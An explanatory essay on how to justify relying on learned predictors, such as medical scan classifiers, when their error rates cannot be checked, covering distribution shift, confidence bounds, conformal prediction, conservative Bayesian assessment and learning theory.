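# Justifying trust in learned predictors whose error rates cannot be checked

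## What it means not to know a predictor's error rate

A learned predictor is a rule that a computer works out from examples and then applies to new cases. Spam filters and programs that sort X-rays into healthy and diseased are learned predictors. Nobody writes the rule by hand, and in a large neural network it is hard to read the rule off the finished program, so people who want to rely on a predictor usually count its mistakes on cases with known answers. Often they cannot do this because mistakes are too rare, the right answers never arrive, or the cases have changed since the last count. Statisticians, philosophers and decision theorists have proposed reasons for and against relying on a predictor in these situations.

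Take a program that reads medical scans. Its developers tested it on 1,000 scans from one hospital, all with diagnoses already confirmed, and it got 50 wrong. They now offer it to a different hospital, where doctors confirm a diagnosis months or years after the scan and for many patients never do. How often will the program be wrong there?

### The basic terms

The program is the predictor, and the confirmed diagnosis is the label, the right answer against which one marks a prediction. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define a predictor's accuracy as the probability that its answer matches the label on a case drawn at random from a population. The error rate is the complement. For a predictor f and a population P of scans X with labels Y,

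error rate of f in P = Pr[ f(X) ≠ Y ].

A program has an error rate only for a particular population of patients, scanners and referral habits, so this program has one error rate at the test hospital and another at the new hospital.

The test error is the share of wrong answers on labelled cases that the developers kept out of training, here 50/1,000 or 5%. Developers use this known figure to estimate the program's probability of error, which is unknown. Grote and colleagues stress that developers can use a test set only once. If they try ten programs on the same 1,000 scans and keep the one with the lowest test error, that test error will tend to be lower than the program's true probability of error.

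The quality of the estimate depends on how the scans were selected for the test. The usual assumption is that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each scan is drawn at random from the same fixed population, regardless of which others are drawn. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that every ordering of the same cases be equally probable. Suppose all 1,000 scans came from a single machine and nobody knows whether it is well adjusted. An error on one scan is evidence of bad adjustment, which raises the probability of an error on the next, so the errors are not independent. They are still exchangeable because it makes no difference which scan came earlier.

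If the new hospital's scans are added to the end of the list, position 1,001 becomes very informative, because the patients, machines and staff all change there. A difference between the population a predictor was tested on and the population it is used on is called a distribution shift, and it violates both assumptions.

A shift can matter without being dramatic. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 test patients were ill, and that the program missed 40 of them and raised false alarms for 10 of the 500 healthy ones. At the new hospital, only one patient in a hundred is ill. The program still misses 8% of the ill and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy. Its error rate falls from 5% to about 2.1%, but it is a worse tool for anyone who has to act on its alarms, because about two of every three are now false, compared with about one in fifty at the test hospital.

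Theorems about error rates give either finite-sample bounds or asymptotic guarantees. A finite-sample bound holds at a stated number of cases. For example, by Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate measured on 1,000 i.i.d. scans has less than a 5% chance of being more than 4.3 percentage points away from the true error rate. An asymptotic guarantee concerns only what happens as the number of cases grows without limit. The main example is consistency, which means that as the training data grow, the error rate of the predictors a learning method produces converges to the lowest achievable in that population. That rate may still be high. If a scanner's images are too blurred to show a third of the tumours, no rule can find those tumours, so even a consistent method will produce predictors that miss them.

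### How checking fails

Fifty errors in a test of 1,000 scans are enough to give a useful estimate of a program's error rate. But the errors that frighten a hospital are usually rarer. Suppose the program passes a torn aorta as normal once in 100,000 scans. A test of 1,000 scans would show no such error 99 times out of 100. It would almost certainly show none if the rate were one in ten million, either, so a clean test hardly separates the two rates. More money can buy a larger test, but the developers would need a million labelled scans to expect even ten such errors. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, adds that data in many fields have fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. These cases also vary so much that a test set with plenty of them can still leave many out.

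Daily use of a predictor does not make up for not knowing its error rate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that a run of satisfactory results can increase people's reliance on a system faster than their reasons to rely on it. Severe failures may then be too rare to correct this overreliance.

At the new hospital, most of the labels do not exist, though some will become available with time. For *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, researchers collected mammograms from Østfold Hospital in Norway that an AI model had scored as high-risk in women without cancer. To confirm the women were cancer-free, they required two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. In six years, a hospital may well replace the scanner and perhaps the program.

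Labels that arrive late can also be ambiguous. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers were diagnosed between screenings. On review, radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 mammograms and none in the other 82. A program that classified all 119 as healthy would have made 119 errors if the label means "cancer before the next screening", but 37 if it means "cancer visible on the scan".

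When a predictor's users lack labels, they can pay for a substitute. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider letting AI report normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, and point out that this would end the usual discrepancy audits. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has passed as normal. Hospitals could then count how often radiologists disagree with the AI, though not how often a diagnosis is wrong. This would also use some of the radiologists' time that the AI was meant to save; *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes such labelling as laborious. Few hospitals seem to pay for it. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

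Some labels cannot be obtained at all. When a diagnostic program flags a patient and the patient starts treatment, nobody learns how the illness would have progressed untreated. Patients whom the program classifies as healthy may move away and leave no further record.

A model's error rate can also change with the population, and radiology offers some evidence of what the new hospital should expect. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six models that researchers had tested on both internal and external data. All six did somewhat worse on the external data, often with the largest loss in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly passes. Six is a small sample, but other studies support the finding. The models in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* lost an average of 0.12 in AUC, the probability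 that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. Coin tossing scores 0.5, so a loss of 0.12 is large. *MammoDiff* describes a mammogram program tested at a single institution, and its developers write that their own figure is probably optimistic for any other centre.

One reason for such losses is that a program can learn features of the hospital instead of the disease. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that did this. It performed well in internal tests, but its results differed greatly between hospitals. Test error cannot reveal the problem because the test scans contain the same misleading features. Two programs with the same 50 errors can behave quite differently at the new hospital, which Duede discusses as underspecification.

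Money helps most when the problem is a changed population. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that every institution test a program on representative local data before using it and monitor it afterwards. With a thousand confirmed scans of its own, the new hospital would be in the same position as the test hospital. But it lacks confirmed scans, so it has to solve the labelling problem first. The population also keeps changing. Kopanitsa followed four unmodified clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation, and none kept performing as it had in validation.

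Suppose the vendor has no local count but can offer a theorem that the learning method behind the program is consistent. Consistency concerns convergence to a limit, and changing the first million terms of a sequence does not change its limit. A method whose programs are no better than coin tosses up to a million training scans, and excellent after that, can be just as consistent as a method that does well from the first thousand. The hospital cannot tell from the theorem which kind it is buying. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from statistics, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates averages by means of a long random walk. Its estimates converge to the exact values as the walk gets longer, but typically no one can compute a bound on the error for a particular finite walk.

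Spending more money or time does not fix a guarantee of this kind. Training on more scans moves the program further along the sequence, but it doesn't show how far the program still has to go. The hospital can pay to test the finished program on labelled local scans, but then the test, rather than the theorem, justifies relying on the program.

### The insurer's position

An insurer also predicts under uncertainty. If 600 of last year's 10,000 drivers of a similar age, with similar cars in similar districts, made a claim, the insurer expects about 6% to do so this year and sets the premium accordingly, without any theory of why a particular driver crashes. The insurer is usually comfortable doing this because claims are frequent, drivers report them promptly to get paid, and this year's drivers mostly resemble last year's.

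The user of the scan program has counts from elsewhere, or a promise about the limit, or neither. The insurer's inference is also uncertain, because deciding what counts as "similar" takes judgement and new kinds of car come onto the roads. But an insurer who gets the rate wrong loses money and finds out within a year or two. A hospital whose program passes ill patients as healthy can keep a spotless record for much longer, because an undiscovered error looks the same in its files as a correct answer.

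### When each answer can be checked by itself

Insurers and hospitals both use rates because they cannot know the outcome of a single case in advance. Similarly, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) ties reliability in machine learning to a model's overall track record because people establish reliability by induction. The track record no longer matters when someone can check each answer on the spot.

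The clearest cases come from mathematics in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that no human-readable paper came with it. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check of all 175,187 modules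 also found no errors.

None of these checks used any figure for how often Claude's proofs are wrong. The arithmetic shows why. Let q be the share of correct proofs among those a system produces, and a the chance that the checker passes an incorrect one. If the checker passes every correct proof, then

Pr[ wrong, given that it passed ] = (1 − q)a / ((1 − q)a + q).

If the checker never passes a wrong proof (a = 0), the chance that a passed proof is wrong is zero for any system whose rate of correct proofs, q, is above zero. Theorems from a system that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 are then as certain as those from a system that never errs. If the checker passes one in a million wrong proofs (a = 0.000001), a passed proof from the same bad system has only about a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

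A reader still has to trust the checker and the formal statement. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a bug in Lean's kernel let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. By October, Lean shipped with four additional checkers, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that comes with a formal proof of its own consistency. A person has to read the formal statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. For around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result.

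The scan program's answers come with no certificate of this sort. A doctor can check an answer with a biopsy or by waiting, but a hospital that did this for every patient would have little need for the program. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes an intermediate option, a four-tier certificate that rates the support behind a single recommendation. However, the tier can change depending on which language model supplies the evidence, and strong support does not confirm a diagnosis.

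### Reliable, justified, worth using

The program is reliable at the new hospital if it is right there often enough for the purpose. That is either true or false, even if no one ever finds out which.

Whether a program is reliable and whether anyone is justified in believing so are separate questions, because the second depends on the evidence they have. The program may be wrong on only 3% of the new hospital's scans while the staff have no good reason to think so. Duede points out that a model's internal process is not necessarily unreliable just because scientists cannot evaluate it. A hospital could also run a careful local test, draw an unluckily easy sample of scans, and end up with a justified but false belief that the program is reliable.

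Whether to use a predictor with an unknown error rate depends partly on the alternatives and the harm each kind of mistake would do. Nash and colleagues report a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. For a patient in that queue, the alternative to an unverified program may be a month without any reading. Given the same evidence, a hospital with radiologists to spare could sensibly decline to use the program.

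## Inferring an error rate from counted errors

Before 1700, Jacob Bernoulli, a professor in Basel, worked out a mathematical basis for the insurer's inference from last year's claims to this year's. In 1703 he described it in a letter to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who doubted that it could work. Beeley (2025) quotes both men in *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi*.

Bernoulli considered an urn of white and black pebbles in an unknown proportion, from which someone repeatedly draws a pebble, notes its colour and puts it back. He asked whether the probability that the observed share of white pebbles is close to the true share keeps rising with more draws, or levels off at some value, such as two thirds. He proved that it rises past any level short of certainty. He also showed that if three fifths of the pebbles are white, 25,550 draws are enough to put the odds above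 1,000 to 1 that the observed share is within two percentage points of the true one.

Leibniz replied that contingent events depend on infinitely many circumstances, which a finite number of observations cannot determine. Nature has regular patterns, but they hold "only for the most part". His example was that new diseases keep appearing, so no record of past deaths, however long, limits how people may die in future. A. P. Dempster, in the preface to *Translations from James Bernoulli* (Sung, 1966), still finds this argument worth thinking about, and separates it from a more technical problem. Bernoulli's theorem describes the samples that a known proportion will produce, but the person at the urn has to infer an unknown proportion from a sample. Bernoulli apparently thought the step from sample to proportion was obvious.

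Statisticians can now justify that step for a fixed urn. They have no general answer to Leibniz's point about new diseases, which is an early description of distribution shift.

### From 50 errors to an interval

The scan program made 50 errors on 1,000 test scans. Let e be its true error rate in the population the scans came from, and ê its test error, here 5%. Write Z = 1 for a scan the program gets wrong and Z = 0 for one it gets right, so that ê is the average of n = 1,000 such values. For any positive number s, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches c or more with probability at most m/c) gives

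Pr[ ê − e ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−snt) × E[ exp(s(Z₁ − e)) ] × … × E[ exp(s(Zₙ − e)) ].

The right-hand side splits into a product because the scans are independent. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed that each expectation is at most exp(s²/8), whatever the value of e. The whole bound is then exp(−snt + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

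Pr[ |ê − e| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043, which is the 4.3 percentage points given earlier. If ê is within 4.3 points of e, then e is within 4.3 points of ê. The bound holds for every possible e, so we can use it without knowing e. For the scan program, the interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%.

That interval is wide because Hoeffding's bound also has to hold for a program that is wrong half the time, whose test results vary the most. An exact calculation for 50 errors in 1,000 gives roughly 3.7% to 6.5%. Hoeffding's bound is popular because it is simple and also works for graded losses between 0 and 1. Halving the width takes four times as many scans with either method, and an interval of one point either side takes about 18,400 scans with Hoeffding's bound.

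The interval is also wider for any subgroup. Only 500 of the test patients were ill, and the program missed 40 of them. Hoeffding's interval for the share of ill patients it misses is 8% plus or minus 6.1 points.

### When the test finds no errors

A program with error rate e makes no errors on n independent scans with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. So if a program makes no errors on n scans, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 1,000 scans with no errors, the upper bound is about 0.3%.

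Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that "95% confidence" in a bound means that a program with a true error rate worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular program meets the bound.

### Why the long run should matter to one hospital

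A hospital buying a program has one interval from one test. Why should it care how often other tests, most of which nobody will run, would have given misleading results?

The statistician Jerzy Neyman justified 95% bounds as a rule of behaviour. A hospital that always relies on them will rely on a false one at most 5% of the time, and the 5% describes the risk of following that rule. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, agree that low long-run error rates are worth having, but they think the main justification is what the method could have detected in the particular case. In their example, a person's weight shows no noticeable change on several well-calibrated scales over some period, and we infer that any gain was too small for the scales to detect. People who use good scales seldom report false gains, but we believe the result about this person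 because these scales would have shown a larger gain.

Mayo and Cox generalize this into the principle that data agreeing with a hypothesis are evidence against a discrepancy of a given size only if such a discrepancy would very probably have produced a worse fit. A program with a 0.3% error rate would have made at least one error on the 1,000 scans with 95% probability, so the clean test is good evidence that the rate is below 0.3%. A program with a 0.01% rate would have made an error only about one time in ten, so the same test is almost no evidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

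The two readings can lead to different calculations. Suppose a vendor tosses a coin to decide whether to test on 100 scans or 10,000. On a strict long-run reading, the vendor can legitimately quote how often this procedure misleads people, averaged over the toss. But that average is no use to a hospital that knows the test used 100 scans. Mayo and Cox ask for long-run calculations that are as relevant as possible to the case in hand, which here means a calculation for 100 scans. I expect their reading to be the one that matters to someone making a single purchase.

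It still leaves out how common bad programs are. Suppose 99 of every 100 programs miss a condition once in 1,000 scans, and the remaining one never does. A bad program has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 scans without a miss, so about five bad programs pass for each good one. A hospital that buys a program that passed would therefore get a bad one about five times in six. Anyone who knows what share of programs are bad should use that figure, which requires Bayes' theorem and a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one believes before the test.

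### What the test has to be like

The calculations so far assume that the developers drew the test scans at random from the population on which the hospital will use the program, that the program stays the same, that the labels are correct, and that nobody used the test scans to choose the program.

Random sampling fails when errors cluster. Salako and Zhao model this with two parameters, the error rate and the probability that an error is followed by another. If a program is wrong on 1% of scans and its errors are independent, it has about four chances in 100,000 of making no errors on 1,000 scans. If the errors come in runs of about 100, perhaps because a scanner drifts out of adjustment until its next service, the chance is about 90%, so an error-free test is very weak evidence of a low error rate. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

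Sampling from the wrong population is a separate problem, and drawing more scans at the test hospital does not correct it. Experiments on new data have measured how far accuracy can fall as a result.

Retraining a program or changing its alarm threshold produces a different predictor, and the old error count does not apply to it. This is true even when the developers have only corrected a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the software.

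Wrong labels bias the count of errors. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect program has a test error of about 3%, and a program that is actually wrong on 5% of scans has a test error of about 7.7%. A larger test makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. Random label errors make the program look worse than it is, but if the doctors who supply the labels overlook the same faint tumours as the program, the test error comes out too low.

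Choosing a program by its test error can make that error a considerable underestimate of the program's true error rate. If ten programs are each wrong on 5% of scans and their results vary independently, the lowest test error among them will be about 3.9% on average. Testing the chosen program on fresh scans removes this bias, and theorems about learning account for the choice by widening the interval.

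### Which patients count as similar

Suppose the test was flawless, and a doctor has the program's answer for an 84-year-old man with a pacemaker. How likely is that answer to be wrong?

The program was wrong on 5% of all test patients. Suppose 100 of them were over 80, and it was wrong on 15 of those. Eight of the 100 also had pacemakers, and it was wrong on three of those eight. The man belongs to all of these groups, so the doctor can quote 5%, 15% or 37.5%. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Narrower groups resemble the patient more closely but provide less evidence about the error rate. Hoeffding's interval is 14 points either side for the over-80s. For the eight with pacemakers it is 48 points either side, which is too wide to rule out much.

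Bernoulli knew about the difficulty. One of his rules for conjecture, in Sung's translation, is that general evidence is enough for general questions, but questions about particular people need particular evidence. A man of 20 will usually outlive a man of 60. But if the young man, Peter, is sickly and lives intemperately, and the old man, Paul, looks after himself, Paul may reasonably hope to live longer. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This is sensible, but he left open how reliable the statistics must be, and two narrow classes can give different rates. A statistical model can pool information across age groups and implants, but someone has to assume how age and implants combine.

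This is a problem for the doctor with one answer about one patient, but the hospital's purchasing committee can mostly ignore it because the committee wants the error rate over all patients.

A vendor might argue that its new program can be trusted because its last ten all met the required standard. If the programs are independent trials with the same unknown chance of success, and nothing else is known about that chance, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini discuss gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next program will succeed after n successes in a row, which here is 11/12. But they know of no measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it is unclear whether the new program counts as another trial of the same kind.

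In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used classes of this kind to distinguish risk from uncertainty. In his terms, people face risk when they know how outcomes are distributed in a group of cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. They face uncertainty when they do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost, but someone starting a new kind of business has no such figure.

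The scan program's errors are close to being a risk in Knight's sense at the test hospital, but they are an uncertainty at the new one. This uncertainty is milder than the entrepreneur's because the new hospital's scans form a group, and if somebody labelled enough of them, the uncertainty would become a risk.

### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed a method that uses counted cases without estimating the program's error rate. In conformal prediction the program answers with a set of labels, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the right label at a chosen rate. With 99 labelled scans and an error level of 10%, it works like this:

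1. The developers stop changing the program. For each scan it gives a probability of "diseased" and a probability of "healthy".
2. They run it on 99 labelled scans that they did not use in training. Each scan gets a score, which is one minus the probability the program gave to the correct label. A high score means a bad answer.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say it is 0.8.
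4. For a new scan, they try each label in turn and keep those with a score of at most 0.8, which means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

If the program gives a new scan a 95% probability of "healthy", the answer is "healthy" alone. If it gives 60% to "healthy" and 40% to "diseased", the answer contains both, and the doctor has to examine the scan herself.

If the new scan and the 99 old ones are exchangeable and no two of their scores are equal, the new scan's score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in one of the lowest 90 places, and the answer contains the correct label in exactly those cases. This holds even if the program is bad, but many of a bad program's answers will contain both labels and be useless.

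The 90% is an average over both new patients and possible sets of 99 scans. A hospital has only one such set, so the share of its later patients whose answers contain the right label will typically differ from 90% by a few points.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for each patient. At the new hospital only one patient in a hundred is ill, so a program that answered "healthy" for everyone would be right 99% of the time and miss every ill patient. Developers can fix this by calibrating separately on ill patients, but to find 99 of them, the new hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for about 9,900 people. The separate guarantee would still be an average over ill patients, so the program could nearly always fail for some group of them.

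The proof no longer works after a shift. If the new hospital's scanner produces blurrier images, new scores will tend to be higher than the 99 old ones, so a new score is no longer equally likely to fall in each place in the list. More than 10% of the answers may lack the right label, and the method cannot detect this without new labels.

The shortage of cases that limits the rule of three also limits this method at very low error levels. For an error level of one in 100,000, the developers need at least 99,999 labelled scans. With fewer, the method has to include both labels in every answer.

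### Where counting stops

To show that the program passes a torn aorta as normal less than once in 100,000 scans, the rule of three requires about 300,000 labelled scans without such an error. This is expensive, but a large health service could manage it. The numbers are much larger for flight controls, where the requirement engineers quote most often is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate r, the chance of none in t hours is exp(−rt), which falls to 5% at t = 3/r. The test would therefore have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

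In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a system would run before failing if its chance of failure on a ten-hour flight were one in a billion. The average is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

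Butler and Finelli also describe a system that can feasibly be tested. It receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, so testing takes only about 16 months. The scan program seems closer to this system than to a flight controller, since a computer can work through an archive of scans quickly. But it can take years to find out whether the program's answer for a scan is right. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must check each answer, and that this often takes longer than running the program.

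One proposed solution is to have three teams each write a program and have the programs vote on the output. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs and runs once a second. The system fails when two programs fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of that in any hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it can be anything from zero to about one in 100. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written for the same task on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. This seems likely for programs that read scans too, since a tumour that barely shows will be difficult for all three. Butler and Finelli argue that ruling out shared failures would require testing the voting system for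 as long as a single program.

Finding and correcting faults also gets slower as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the average time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults are harder to find because they rarely cause failures.

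Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a failure-free run of length t₀ says about the next one. With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates alike, the probability of surviving a further time t works out as

Pr[ no failure for a further t ] = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so after a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is 50%. Similarly, after 1,000 scans without an error, a flat prior gives a probability of almost exactly 50% that the next 1,000 will also be free of errors.

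The paper calls the flat prior "rather unrealistic", since engineers usually know something about their software. It also considers an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one example, the engineer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test added only four percentage points. The paper suggests designing plants and aircraft so that nobody has to rely on such software alone, and cites British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand.

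### Assuming the worst prior

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so the prior needs to be justified. An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% confident that a program is good enough, but hardly anyone can justify a prior that gives a probability for every possible error rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they are willing to defend. The method then finds the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit these statements.

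Take the program's dangerous misses, such as torn aortas. The hospital requires a rate of at most b = 1 in 1,000 scans. An assessor asserts, with confidence a = 90%, that the rate is no higher than t = 1 in 10,000, and says nothing more. The program then gets through n scans without a dangerous miss. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because among the good rates this one makes a clean run least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean run is most likely among the unacceptable rates. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's confidence that the rate meets the hospital's requirement is then at least

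a(1 − t)ⁿ / [ a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ ].

This is a simple case of a theorem about classifiers in driverless cars, which Salako and Muhammad (2026) prove in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

| Confidence before the test | Confidence after 1,000 clean scans | Clean scans needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 830 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
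| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |

Supporting the same claim by the rule of three would take about 3,000 scans. The confident assessor needs far fewer, and the sceptical one needs nearly twice as many.

A single dangerous miss reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of further clean scans can raise it. The assessor's statement doesn't exclude an error rate of zero, so the worst prior can now put the whole 90% there. A program with a rate of zero could not have made the error, so only the unacceptable rates remain. To avoid this, the assessor must also assert a lower bound above zero. If that bound is 1 in 100,000, about 5,400 scans with one miss are enough for 95% confidence.

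The part of a prior that an assessor has not justified can change the amount of testing required about tenfold. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a flat prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst prior consistent with them, the number rises to 46,861. They stress that this kind of caution is relative, because the worst prior depends on the assessor's statements, the statistical model and the claim.

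*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to neural networks by treating the error rate as a probability of failure per demand. An assessor might assert an average failure rate, a level of confidence in some bound on that rate, or a probability that the system is perfect. The basic version assumes a frozen network in an unchanging environment, so it must meet the same conditions as any other count.

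A classifier's error rate counts false alarms and missed diseases alike, though they can do different amounts of harm. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, shows that among classifiers with the same expected loss, the one that is right most often is the one whose failures do the most harm on average. If a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a program that misses tumours on 1% of all scans and one that raises false alarms on 10% do equal harm on average, though the second is wrong ten times as often.

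The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad examines what happens when a log records errors without their type. The conservative method can then give more confidence than it would if the types were known. An assessor who has a lower limit for the total error rate, and knows only that one error occurred, can eventually regain 95% confidence. If the same assessor learns that the error was a false alarm, the worst prior can be one under which a good program never raises false alarms, and the confidence falls permanently to zero. The remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible mix of error types and use the lowest.

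They also test how much the result depends on errors being independent. If an assessor has even slight doubts about independence, their guaranteed confidence rises at first as the clean run gets longer, but later falls and goes to zero in the limit. A good program would produce a very long clean run, but so would an unreliable one if conditions happened to stay easy.

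## What theorems about learning guarantee

The intervals in the previous section assume that the developers finished the program before anyone drew the test scans. Developers who used every labelled scan for training have none left for testing. They still know the training error, the share of training scans the program gets wrong, but it is probably too low because they picked the program for doing well on those scans. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out how far too low it can be. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined successful learning in a way now called "probably approximately correct". Under this definition, a method succeeds if, given enough examples, it very probably produces a rule whose error rate is close to the lowest in some family of rules.

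### Choosing among a thousand rules

The law of large numbers applies to a rule fixed in advance. Sterkenburg (2024) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that a learning method can pick a different rule for each set of data, so guarantees for it require a stronger law that holds simultaneously for every rule it might pick.

Suppose the developers write down N = 1,000 rules before they see any data, and then keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on n = 10,000 labelled scans. Statisticians call this method empirical risk minimization. For any one of the rules, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error ê is t or more away from the true error rate e to 2 exp(−2nt²). The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

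Pr[ |ê − e| ≥ t for at least one rule ] ≤ 2N exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln(40N) / 2n), which here is 0.023. With 95% probability, all thousand rules have training errors within 2.3 percentage points of their true error rates, including the rule the developers kept, however they chose it. For a single rule fixed in advance, the margin would be 1.4 points. Having a thousand rules to choose from widens the margin by less than one point because N enters the formula only through its logarithm.

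The same margin limits how much better another of the thousand rules could have been. The chosen rule's error rate is at most 2.3 points above its training error, its training error is no higher than that of the best rule, and the best rule's training error is at most 2.3 points above its true error rate. So the chosen rule is at most 4.6 points worse than the best. This guarantee only compares the chosen rule with others on the list, so if the best of them is wrong on 40% of scans, the chosen rule could be wrong on 44%.

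A neural network with a million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 50,000 training cases, t is 14.9, or 1,490 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound rules nothing out, and researchers call it vacuous. Getting t below 1 would take about 11 million cases, and reducing it to five percentage points would take 4.4 billion. A vacuous bound isn't evidence that the network is bad, since it would be vacuous for an excellent one too.

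### Infinite families of rules

Many families of rules are infinite. "Call the scan diseased if its brightest spot is brighter than c" is a different rule for every number c, but on n scans these rules can produce at most n + 1 different sets of answers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted sets of answers instead of rules.

A family shatters a set of scans if, for every possible way of labelling them, it contains a rule that gives exactly those labels. The family's VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. The brightness rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can call the darker of two scans diseased and the brighter one healthy. Straight lines that divide points on a page have a VC dimension of 3. When n is larger than d, the number of possible sets of answers grows roughly like n to the power d, which is much slower than 2 to the power n. One standard form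 of the resulting bound holds with 95% probability for every rule in the family at once:

e ≤ ê + √( [ d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln 80 ] / n ).

With 10,000 scans, the margin is 3.9 points for d = 1 and 9.5 points for d = 10. Sterkenburg describes the field's central theorem, which is that a single sample size is large enough for every population if and only if the family's VC dimension is finite.

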